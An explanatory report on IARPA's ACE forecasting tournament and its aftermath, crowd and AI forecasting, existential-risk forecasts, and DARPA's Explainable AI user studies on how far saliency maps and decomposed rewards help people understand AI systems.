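In the middle weeks of a question, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8 percent, and putting untrained people into teams reduced theirs by about 18 percent. Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in the first week than untrained people working alone were in the last, although they had much less news to draw on.

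Random assignment makes the results for training and teamwork good evidence of cause and effect. It is harder to say why the superforecasters did so well. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept up their accuracy for two years in a row, although some experts had expected them to fall back toward the average. Luck alone can't explain this, but the researchers put the top performers into elite teams without leaving a similar group in ordinary conditions for comparison. Superforecasters also put in far more effort, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The results therefore can't separate the effects of talent, effort and good colleagues.

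*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined the traits of good forecasters among 743 participants who had made more than 150,000 forecasts. Reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, as did spending longer on a question and updating the answer more often. The participants were more intelligent and better informed than the general population, so these results may not hold for everyone.

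### How the algorithm combined forecasts

Good Judgment's biggest gain came from the way it combined people's forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruits, training, and teams or markets with gains of roughly 10 percent each, and the aggregation algorithm with a further 35 percent over a plain average. These figures can't be added together because each uses a different comparison.

The project tried many versions of the algorithm. The best ones worked roughly like this:

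1. Take people's latest forecasts, and give less weight to older ones.
2. Give more weight to people who have been accurate before, or whose expertise and test results suggest that they will be.
3. Push the combined forecast away from 50 percent, toward 0 or 100. Researchers call this step extremizing.

Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record says 80 percent, and two with ordinary records say 60. The plain average is about 67 percent. If the first forecaster counts double, the average rises to 70 percent. To extremize it, the algorithm turns the probability into odds, 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and raises the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2.6, the odds become about 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The official case study also gives an example of an average of 70 percent becoming 90. Good Judgment used more elaborate formulas and chose the power by finding what worked best.

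Extremizing makes sense if the forecasters know different things. If three people each reach 70 percent for a different reason, someone who knew all three reasons would probably be more confident than any of them. Moving the forecast from 70 to 90 percent improves the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.98 to 1.62 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70 percent happen more than 80 percent of the time.

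Making forecasts more extreme may help the agencies' own analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* describes a 2014 study in which Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident. This adjustment could remove much of that bias.

### Was the margin 50 percent or 70?

The official case study gives ACE's goal as an improvement of more than 50 percent and Good Judgment's final margin as more than 70 percent. The goal matches the solicitation's targets for the last two years, but the margin is harder to confirm. Tetlock and colleagues report that Good Judgment's best algorithms beat the control group's plain average by 60 percent and the other teams by 40 percent. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes margins of 60 percent over the control group in the first year and 78 percent in the second.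 IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day*, a briefing for a later program, claimed only that the team had beaten benchmark methods by more than 50 percent.

The accounts disagree about what the control group was. The solicitation called for a separate group recruited by the government, while Tetlock and colleagues describe people randomly assigned to work alone without training, which sounds like one arm of Good Judgment's own experiment. All these accounts put the margin above 50 percent, which is the safest figure to use. The margin is a reduction in error, not an increase in the number of events Good Judgment called correctly. If the control group had an error score of 0.40, a 60 percent improvement would mean a score of 0.16.

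Good Judgment met IARPA's final-year target by the end of the first year, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*. IARPA cancelled the other four teams' contracts after two years. That was a reasonable way to spend the remaining money, but it ended the competition between independent teams. The losing teams had made useful discoveries, including a way to tell which members of a crowd contribute to its accuracy and which just follow the others.

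The contest between teams is also weaker evidence about methods than Good Judgment's internal experiments. A team could lose because its algorithm was worse or because its volunteers stopped participating. Outsiders can now check some of the results themselves, because IARPA (2017) publicly released millions of Good Judgment's forecasts.

### Did amateurs beat analysts who could read secrets?

The best-known claim about ACE is that its top forecasters were 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published the claim on 1 November 2013 and attributed it to a participant in the project. He compared the top forecasters with the average for analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". By the following April, The Washington Times (2014) was repeating the figure from an NPR report and describing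 the forecasters as average people.

The study that people now usually cite for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and his colleagues compared Good Judgment with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which IARPA had helped launch on the agencies' classified network in 2010. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, estimate that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the market over its lifetime, trading in points instead of money. Goldstein's team used 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Good Judgment's best method had an average error of 0.15, which was 34.7 percent lower than the classified market's 0.23.

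The winning method in that comparison combined forecasts from both regular forecasters and superforecasters, using Good Judgment's weighting and extremizing, while the analysts had only a prediction market, so it did not directly compare superforecasters with analysts. The most careful criticism is by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review from the research consultancy Arb. They note that in Goldstein's study Good Judgment's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that the plain average of its forecasters did noticeably worse. This suggests that much of the advantage came from the algorithm. If so, the same algorithm might have helped the analysts just as much, but nobody has published that test.

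Goldstein's team also picked the best method after seeing the results, which usually makes the chosen method look better than it is. This probably made little difference here, because several of Good Judgment's other methods came within 2 percent of the best one.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of Good Judgment, accept that the study had no separate group of superforecasters. They add that fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the finished study can't have been his source. The closest comparison comes from the following year, when a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. It is indirect because the superforecasters and the analysts answered questions in different years.

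In a reply to Arb's review, Christian Ruhl raised another doubt, that the classified market may be a poor measure of what experts know about their own subjects. Analysts specialise, but the questions covered many subjects. Someone who studied the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work.

The fairest reading is that a large, well-organised crowd using public information beat a classified prediction market by about a third. That is still impressive, because access to secrets should have helped the market, but it doesn't show that talented amateurs understand the world better than analysts do.

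Policymakers usually get written reports from analysts rather than market prices, and reports are even harder to score. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked readers to translate reports into probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classified market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to what happened than the readers' translations were. Mandel (2019) disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. According to technicalities and colleagues, one of his objections was that readers who were better forecasters produced more accurate translations. The comparison may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

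### What the scoring rule left out

ACE could score forecasts only on questions with definite answers, which many important questions lack. Steven Rieber, who managed the program after Matheny, gave Popular Science an example from that year's official threat assessment, which expected "friction" to grow around Taiwan. Policymakers care about friction, but nobody has defined it precisely enough to score a forecast about it. A common solution is to replace one vague question with several precise ones, such as how many military flights will cross a certain line by a certain date. Someone then has to judge whether those questions capture the original worry, which the Brier score doesn't measure.

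The score also weights every question equally. IARPA's sample questions included how many mobile phones the world would be using and whether a country would default on its debt. A team could improve its average by getting better at easy subjects while missing the event that mattered most. One of the losing teams proposed a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, partly because it lets decision makers consider the consequences of false alarms.

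Good Judgment's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and at most 418, so the results show little about events five or twenty years away. In earlier research by Tetlock, experts forecasting up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical models. But he had promised them anonymity and had not designed the study to get their best work.

The Brier score also barely penalizes forecasters for calling a rare event impossible. Suppose each of 100 possible disasters has a 1 percent chance of happening, and one of them happens. A forecaster who said 1 percent every time has an average Brier score of 0.0198, while one who said every disaster was impossible scores 0.0200. The second forecaster's mistake is dangerous, but the difference in scores would be too small to notice among ordinary questions. A logarithmic score, another proper rule, would give the second forecaster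 an infinite penalty. Mellers and colleagues found that their main results held under logarithmic scoring too, but this doesn't make up for having few rare disasters to test.

The result of a single question reveals little about a forecasting method. In the first year, IARPA asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Good Judgment's best forecasters started at about 20 percent, which was how often such confrontations had happened in similar periods, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was yes. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This doesn't show that the teams' method was worse, because an event with a sound 20 percent forecast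 should still happen one time in five.

Explanations also didn't count toward the accuracy score. IARPA asked each forecaster for reasons, but wanted no more than a couple of lines. An official can learn from a probability how likely a coup is, but not what might cause or prevent it. Samotin and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, in which an accurate forecast can be too narrow or technical to help with a major decision. Rieber acknowledged that forecasting also can't establish whether a country has a secret weapons program today, or why two countries went to war.

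### The programs that followed

IARPA's next programs tried to fill some of these gaps. One of them, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, combined human and machine forecasting. ACE could handle only as many questions as its volunteers had time for, and regular forecasting took each of them about an hour a week. IARPA wanted to find out which questions, and which parts of a question, were worth a person's time. SAGE, a system built for the competition by a team at the University of Southern California, showed people the predictions of statistical models and then combined both kinds of forecast. SAGE was more accurate than a baseline that used only human forecasts.

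In a later contest, run through the website HeroX, outsiders received a continuous stream of human forecasts and competed to improve on a baseline. First prize was $33,000. Another program, ForeST, ran a science and technology tournament called SciCast, which IARPA describes as the largest in the world on those subjects.

CREATE dealt with reasoning, and its teams built software to help groups of people gather evidence, construct arguments and criticise one another's work. This was closer to analysts' daily work, but it lacked ACE's greatest advantage, which was that forecasts could eventually be checked against events. People had to judge the quality of the arguments instead. Rieber later returned to the subject with REASON, a program in which AI gives analysts instant suggestions for improving their reports.

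FOCUS studied counterfactuals, or questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. ACE had included conditional questions, such as how fast the eurozone would grow if a certain country defaulted, but researchers could not score those forecasts if the country did not default. FOCUS used simulated worlds, including the strategy game Civilization V, which researchers could run again with one thing changed. There is far less public evidence about the results of CREATE and FOCUS than about those of ACE. Even a clear success in FOCUS would not show whether people who are good at predicting a game with fixed rules and known moves can also judge how a different decision would have changed real politics.

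## What became of the forecasting methods after the tournaments?

When ACE ended in 2015, the intelligence agencies were already running a classified prediction market and had a tested way of combining forecasts. By 2020 the market had closed, and its forecasts had rarely appeared in finished intelligence reports. The methods found more use elsewhere, in a British government tournament, in businesses and in research on the risk of human extinction.

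### The classified market

Analysts could choose whether to use the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. IARPA, which had helped launch it, needed another office to take it over and bring its forecasts into analysts' work. Samotin and colleagues found that the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, accepted this role but later handed the market back. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a mature system was outside their mandate, and the funding expired in 2020.

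One official estimated that finished reports had cited the market 10 to 20 times in total. That is about one citation per 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts. The agencies circulated Good Judgment's training course among analysts, but none of the 25 officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the results of a Good Judgment-style poll in a finished report.

### Why so few analysts used it

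Samotin and colleagues held their interviews between June 2021 and May 2022 and sorted the answers under five possible obstacles. Most interviewees named more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers can't act on a numerical probability |
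| Doubts about value | 48% | Few people know the market's track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to experiment |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust an unfamiliar method |

Analysts build careers on knowing a subject well, but the market gave a junior outsider's forecast the same standing as a senior specialist's. It also recorded how accurate each person's forecasts were, and one interviewee thought mid-level officials would dread a record of where they had been wrong. A former analyst had never realised the market was useful and had assumed it was for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

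The people who read intelligence reports weren't asking for the forecasts either. According to one interviewee, few major foreign policy decisions depend on whether an event's probability is 20 or 40 percent. Another complained that the designers had focused on what they could measure and so made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

When researchers tried to compare the market with written reports, the questions they used could miss what officials needed to know to make decisions. In a fictional example modelled on the classified originals, a report warns that a country is at greater risk of widespread internal violence. To make this scorable, the researchers asked whether fighting between two named groups would kill at least 100 of their members within a week, with at least ten deaths on each side, before a set date. The answer could be no even if the country collapsed in some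 other way, so an official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy would also need the original warning.

The same comparison gave analysts some reason to doubt the market. It was more accurate than the reports on average, but it was badly calibrated. Only four of its 15 forecasts between 60 and 80 percent came true. The reports were also useful for more than their predictions. In 37 cases, readers moved their own estimate in the opposite direction from the one the report implied after reading it. Their estimates became more accurate in 32 of those cases, presumably because they had learned something from the explanation.

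The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Samotin and colleagues mainly asked what would help future projects last, and inferred the obstacles from the answers. They found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) also draws on 25 interviews. Horowitz worked on both studies, and a nearly identical quotation appears in each, so the two studies probably share much of their evidence.

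Most of the policymakers in the second study said they would rather read a percentage than a phrase. They had good reason, since the agencies' official standard allows "likely" to mean anything from 55 to 80 percent. But people may express this preference in an interview and never ask for a percentage at work, which could explain the complaint that nobody wanted numbers. Several of Samotin's interviewees thought that one senior official demanding to see the crowd's forecast would achieve more than further studies of accuracy. Sixty percent favoured requiring analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality.

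*Keeping Score* (2021), an earlier report from the same University of Pennsylvania centre, put more of the blame on the research programs. Ciocca and colleagues summarise three reasons it gave: some programs advanced the science without a clear user in mind, their benefits were harder to see than those of a stealth aircraft, and research agencies stopped funding the work before it was mature enough for anyone else to adopt. All three fit ACE, which had picked its winner by accuracy. IARPA did test whether users understood the forecasts, but users could understand a forecast and still have no reason to use it.

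The work involved is a less convincing explanation. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment began its own tournament in 2017, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions. The questions had an average time horizon of 521 days, at least four times as long as Good Judgment's. Paal, in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, reports that the tournament took less than half a year of one researcher's work, most of it spent on writing questions. A small group with no training or placement in elite teams again did much better than everyone else, including defence researchers with access to classified information. Paal suspects that the time it takes to learn and apply the methods puts organisations off, but only two of Samotin's 25 interviewees mentioned anything similar.

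### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

Britain launched a similar project, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. It belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who is responsible for analytical standards across the British government, so from the start it had the kind of owner that the American market lacked. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate the chance that China will invade Taiwan by a certain date, or how far Arctic sea ice will retreat. They enter probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site ranks them by accuracy but does not pay them.

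In the program's first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. By November 2021 the total had reached 19,000 forecasts, and in early 2023 the program had about 2,000 forecasters. Ciocca and colleagues present it as a model for the United States, mainly because so many people from so many departments take part.

That is weak evidence of success, because the American market attracted more people and ten times as many forecasts, and analysts still ignored it. A better test would be how often Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts appear in British assessments or change them, but no figures are public for either, or for its accuracy. The British design does avoid some of the American problems. Direct probabilities are easier to enter and explain than market prices, and because forecasters are anonymous, an analyst risks less embarrassment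 by being wrong.

### INFER and its end at RAND

In autumn 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would try again with a new forecasting program, INFER. It grew out of Foretell, a public forecasting site run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence problems ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs. Its public site opened in February 2022 with questions on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. Two more sites were due later that year to serve civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

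In February 2023, INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would put identical science and technology questions to their forecasters and compare the answers. RAND, a research organisation with a long history of defence work, later described the program as it was taking it over, when classified sites were still a future goal. RAND (2024) says its partnership with the program began in February 2024 and the site reopened that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on critical US policy questions. RAND (2025) repeated that goal in May 2025. The initiative has since closed, and RAND keeps the site as a read-only archive of forecasts by several thousand people.

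Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The average answer was 74 percent. The government could still adopt one in that time, but the platform that probably inspired much of the optimism no longer exists.

Because it was outside government, INFER could recruit people without security clearances, and in Samotin's interviews half of those with an opinion favoured a purely unclassified platform. But an outside organisation has even less power than IARPA to change what analysts put in their reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for an incoming administration, recommends that the Director of National Intelligence's office take up crowd forecasting again and attributes the earlier failures to internal politics. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026),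 in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, present forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods, not a replacement, repeating a reassurance that advocates had offered for years.

### Companies and public sites

Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the winning ACE team, sells forecasts and training to businesses and governments. It kept a pool of people with long records of accuracy, which is the part of the method that an intelligence agency would have found hardest to copy. Its clients have already decided that they want probabilities.

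Other companies, including Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs, experimented with internal prediction markets. Paal notes that many such markets improved accuracy, but that most of the organisations that tried them stopped. The intelligence agencies' difficulties were therefore not entirely due to secrecy or government bureaucracy, since companies also have managers who don't want a public estimate of the chance that their project will be late.

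Public prediction markets have grown despite an early setback. In 2003 DARPA sponsored a Policy Analysis Market for trading on political and military events, but shut it down the same year after an outcry over betting on national security. Betting sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi now offer something similar to the public. In the company's own report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) analysed 1,141 markets that Hypermind had run since 2014. When he grouped the prices into five-point bands, they differed from how often the events happened by less than one percentage point on average. Good calibration over twelve years is still impressive, but a site can achieve it partly by offering many easy questions.

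### From IARPA to AI safety

Jason Matheny is the most direct link between these forecasting programs and AI safety. Before joining IARPA, he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and in 2007 he published an article on reducing the risk of extinction. After leaving IARPA, he founded CSET in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy to give policymakers analysis of AI and other new technologies. He worked on technology and national security at the White House from 2021 and became president of RAND in July 2022.

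Foretell started at the centre Matheny had founded, and its successor later moved to RAND while he was in charge there. Open Philanthropy, which also funds a great deal of AI safety research, provided seed funding for INFER and paid for the report by Ciocca and colleagues. By then, people worried about AI were supporting crowd forecasting more reliably than the intelligence agencies were.

Researchers also wanted to use the forecasting methods on AI. Philip Tetlock, who had co-led Good Judgment, helped found the Forecasting Research Institute. Its researchers ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or extinction risk in general.

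ACE had relied on events to settle its questions within months. Nobody will be able to score a forecast about human extinction by 2100 in time for the result to be useful, and if the event happens nobody will be left to do the scoring. The organisers therefore included short-term questions that they could score, and rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for writing good explanations. Participants worked in four stages:

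1. They made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts.
3. They joined mixed teams, in which each side could try to persuade the other.
4. They read the arguments of another mixed team and made their final forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported these median forecasts for 2100 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*:

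| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the two AI rows are those who specialised in AI. They thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument barely changed this. In 2023, a smaller project by the same institute recruited people who strongly disagreed about AI and gave them eight weeks to discuss it. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe this century fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

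The superforecasters and the experts could each give reasons to discount the other's forecasts. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that usually closed within months, where assuming that things will go on much as before tends to work well. That assumption may be misleading for a technology with no close precedent. The experts knew more about AI, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career studying its dangers.

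Some of the short-term questions have been settled. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both badly underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

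The experts were less wrong, so their views on how fast AI will improve deserve somewhat more weight. This is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which also depends on what capable systems do and whether people can control them. Participants who did better on the short-term questions did not have noticeably different views of the long-term risk. The tournament measured the disagreement with unusual care, but ACE's method of waiting to see who was right could not settle it.

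### Machine forecasters

AI systems now compete with the people ACE identified as exceptional forecasters. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs the longest series of direct comparisons. Its *FutureEval* describes two kinds of test. In one, the site gives major AI models the same prompt and scores their answers. In the other, developers enter their own bots in a $50,000 tournament every four months, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and a team of ten professionals forecast 99 of them.

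Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between the ten professionals and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been similarly small in spring 2026, but about 20 points in spring 2025. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so on a yes-or-no question a 20-point lead is equivalent to giving the correct answer a 61 percent probability when the other side gives it 50 percent. A 0.26-point lead is equivalent to 50.1 percent against 50.

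The July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses a Metaculus chart on which AI was still well behind the professionals in May. The tournament result may differ from the chart partly because it pools ten bots that developers built specially for forecasting. Combining forecasts helps machines for much the same reason it helped ACE's volunteers.

In a second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, reports results from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters' score dates from July 2024, so the newest models have answered different questions and the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Some questions come with a current market price. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none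 demonstrably beat it. Matching the superforecasters on ForecastBench therefore doesn't show that an AI system can improve on a market price.

Bots can also give reasons for thousands of forecasts, which no crowd of volunteers had time to do. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints the reasoning of three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and lists their probabilities beside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. An intelligence agency could now run something like ACE every day without recruiting anyone. But the officials who explained why the classified market failed said that analysts had no reason to cite its forecasts and that few decision makers asked for them. They seldom complained about the effort of using it. A more accurate bot would face the same lack of interest.

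## What did DARPA learn from testing AI explanations on people?

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) paid teams to build AI systems that explained their decisions. The teams tested the explanations on about 12,700 people. Some explanations helped, some made no difference, and false ones left people worse off than no explanation.

### A definition built around the user

David Gunning, the first program manager, began planning XAI in 2015. Neural networks had started to outperform older AI methods, but nobody could easily tell why a network gave a particular answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for possible applicants, listed six questions a user might want to ask a system: why it did that, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. The users Gunning had in mind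 were people like an intelligence analyst deciding which alerts to pursue or an operator deciding whether to send a drone on a mission, rather than the engineers who build such systems.

He could have judged explanations by how accurately they described the model. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, concede that an automatic measure would be convenient, but they insist that what counts is how much an explanation helps people, which only psychological experiments can establish. The program had five measures:

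- satisfaction, or whether users found the explanation clear and useful
- the user's mental model, or whether they understood the system well enough to predict what it would do next
- task performance, or whether they did their job better with the explanation
- appropriate trust, or whether they relied on the system when it was right and not when it was wrong
- correctability, an optional extra, or whether they could find and fix its mistakes

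This pushed computer scientists into work that few of them were doing. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey's estimate that 95 percent of papers on explainable AI evaluated algorithms rather than how people used them. But none of the five measures directly tests whether an explanation is true, and a user can be satisfied with a false one. Asking the user to predict the system's behaviour is a better check, though still an indirect one.

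### Eleven teams and no common test

DARPA chose eleven development teams, each with specialists in machine learning and user interfaces. Gunning had expected to pay each team between $800,000 and $2 million a year. The teams worked on two kinds of problem, which DARPA called data analytics and autonomy.

| Problem | What the user has to decide | Lead organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Data analytics | Which of the system's findings in a mass of images, video and text to believe | SRI, Raytheon BBN, UT Dallas, Texas A&M, Rutgers |
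| Autonomy | Which future missions to give to a drone or other agent | Oregon State, PARC, Carnegie Mellon |
| Both | Both | UC Berkeley, UCLA, Charles River Analytics |

Some teams altered neural networks so that their inner parts corresponded to things people could name. Raytheon BBN's system, for example, could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Other teams used models simple enough for people to understand, or experimented on a finished model from outside and built a simpler one that behaved similarly. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It helped the Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, draw up a template for experiments. These compared people using a system with full, partial or no explanations, and people using an ordinary system that could not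 explain itself.

Gunning originally planned for every team to finish by working on one of two common problems set by the evaluator, much as DARPA's speech researchers had worked on shared recordings. In 2021, the managers and the evaluator said they had soon decided that trying many approaches on many problems was more valuable. The Naval Research Laboratory instead scored how well each team had designed its user study. This probably improved the experiments, but it left DARPA with no common score for comparing the eleven teams' explanations. The psychologists also had to give up on a computer model that would predict which explanations worked, and delivered descriptive models instead.

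Gunning had also assumed that the most accurate models would usually be the hardest to explain. By the end of the program, some teams had found that training a system to give explanations could make it more accurate, perhaps because the explanations gave it more to learn from. Matt Turek had taken over from Gunning in 2019, halfway through.

### Highlighting what mattered in a picture

Many teams used saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over an input to show which parts most affected the model's answer. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed one of these methods, partly with XAI money. It needs no access to the model's inner workings:

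1. The software generates many random masks. Each begins as a coarse grid with some cells clear and others black, which the software then enlarges and softens.
2. It lays each mask over the picture, hiding different parts each time, and gives the result to the image classifier.
3. It records the probability that the classifier assigns to a label, such as "cow", for each masked picture.
4. It gives each pixel a score that is high if the label was probable whenever that pixel was visible.

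For N masks, the calculation is:

importance of a pixel = Σ (probability of the label × visibility of the pixel) / (N × average visibility)

Suppose four masks each hide half the picture, and the classifier's probabilities for "cow" under them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. A pixel visible only under the first two masks scores (0.9 + 0.8) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.85. A pixel visible only under the last two scores 0.15, so the classifier relied much more on the part of the picture containing the first pixel.

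A popular classifier detected both sheep and a cow in a photograph of a flock of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the classifier had seen too few black sheep in training, a problem an engineer could fix.

### Explaining a game-playing agent

An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards, typically gives each possible action a number: the total reward it expects to follow. It then takes the action with the highest number. The number alone doesn't tell a person what the agent is trading off. For a simple war game, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, broke it into parts:

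1. They divided the game's score into six types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and penalties for damage to a friendly one.
2. A separate neural network learned to predict the future points of each type.
3. The agent added up the six predictions for each action and chose the action with the highest total.
4. The screen showed the predictions as bars, so that people could compare the actions.

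In symbols, Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), where s is the situation, a is the action and c is the type of reward. Suppose the agent's predicted reward for attacking fort A is 120 points for destroying it minus 40 for harm to its friends, a total of 80. For fort B, it is 70 minus 5, a total of 65. The agent attacks fort A, and the bars show that the larger gain outweighed the greater harm to its friends.

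The researchers added saliency maps for each bar. To make them, they altered one feature of the game at a time, for instance by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the prediction changed.

They tested the explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University who had no training in AI. Some saw the bars, some the maps, some both and some neither. Everyone guessed each of the agent's 14 decisions before seeing it, then described how the agent worked. People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither, but people who saw only one kind did not.

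The bars also helped a few people find a bug. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, an error left over from the random moves it had made in training. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. A safety engineer would still want to find this sort of bug, because the agent's behaviour gave little sign of it.

The explanations helped people much less with prediction. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. On three of them, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and the control group did best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Describing an agent and predicting it are therefore different skills, although Gunning's framework put both under the user's mental model.

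### Maps that pointed to the right place for the wrong answer

SRI's team worked on systems that answer questions about photographs. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people looked at a picture and a question and guessed whether the system would answer correctly. Some also saw an attention map, a heatmap of the areas the system had weighted most heavily. Others saw an improved attention map and an "error map". To make error maps, the researchers trained a second model to predict the system's mistakes and highlighted the parts of the picture that led to each prediction.

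| What people saw | Correct guesses overall | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Attention map chosen for helpfulness, plus error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Attention map trained to resemble human attention, plus error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The ordinary maps did not help people tell whether the system was right. People expected a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant object, but the map did so almost as often when the system was wrong. In one example, the system attended to a dump truck but called it a pickup, so a user who saw the map would trust a wrong answer.

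Ray and colleagues advertise a 30 percent improvement from their new maps, but overall accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on the task. The combination that best helped people spot wrong answers also made them more suspicious of right ones.

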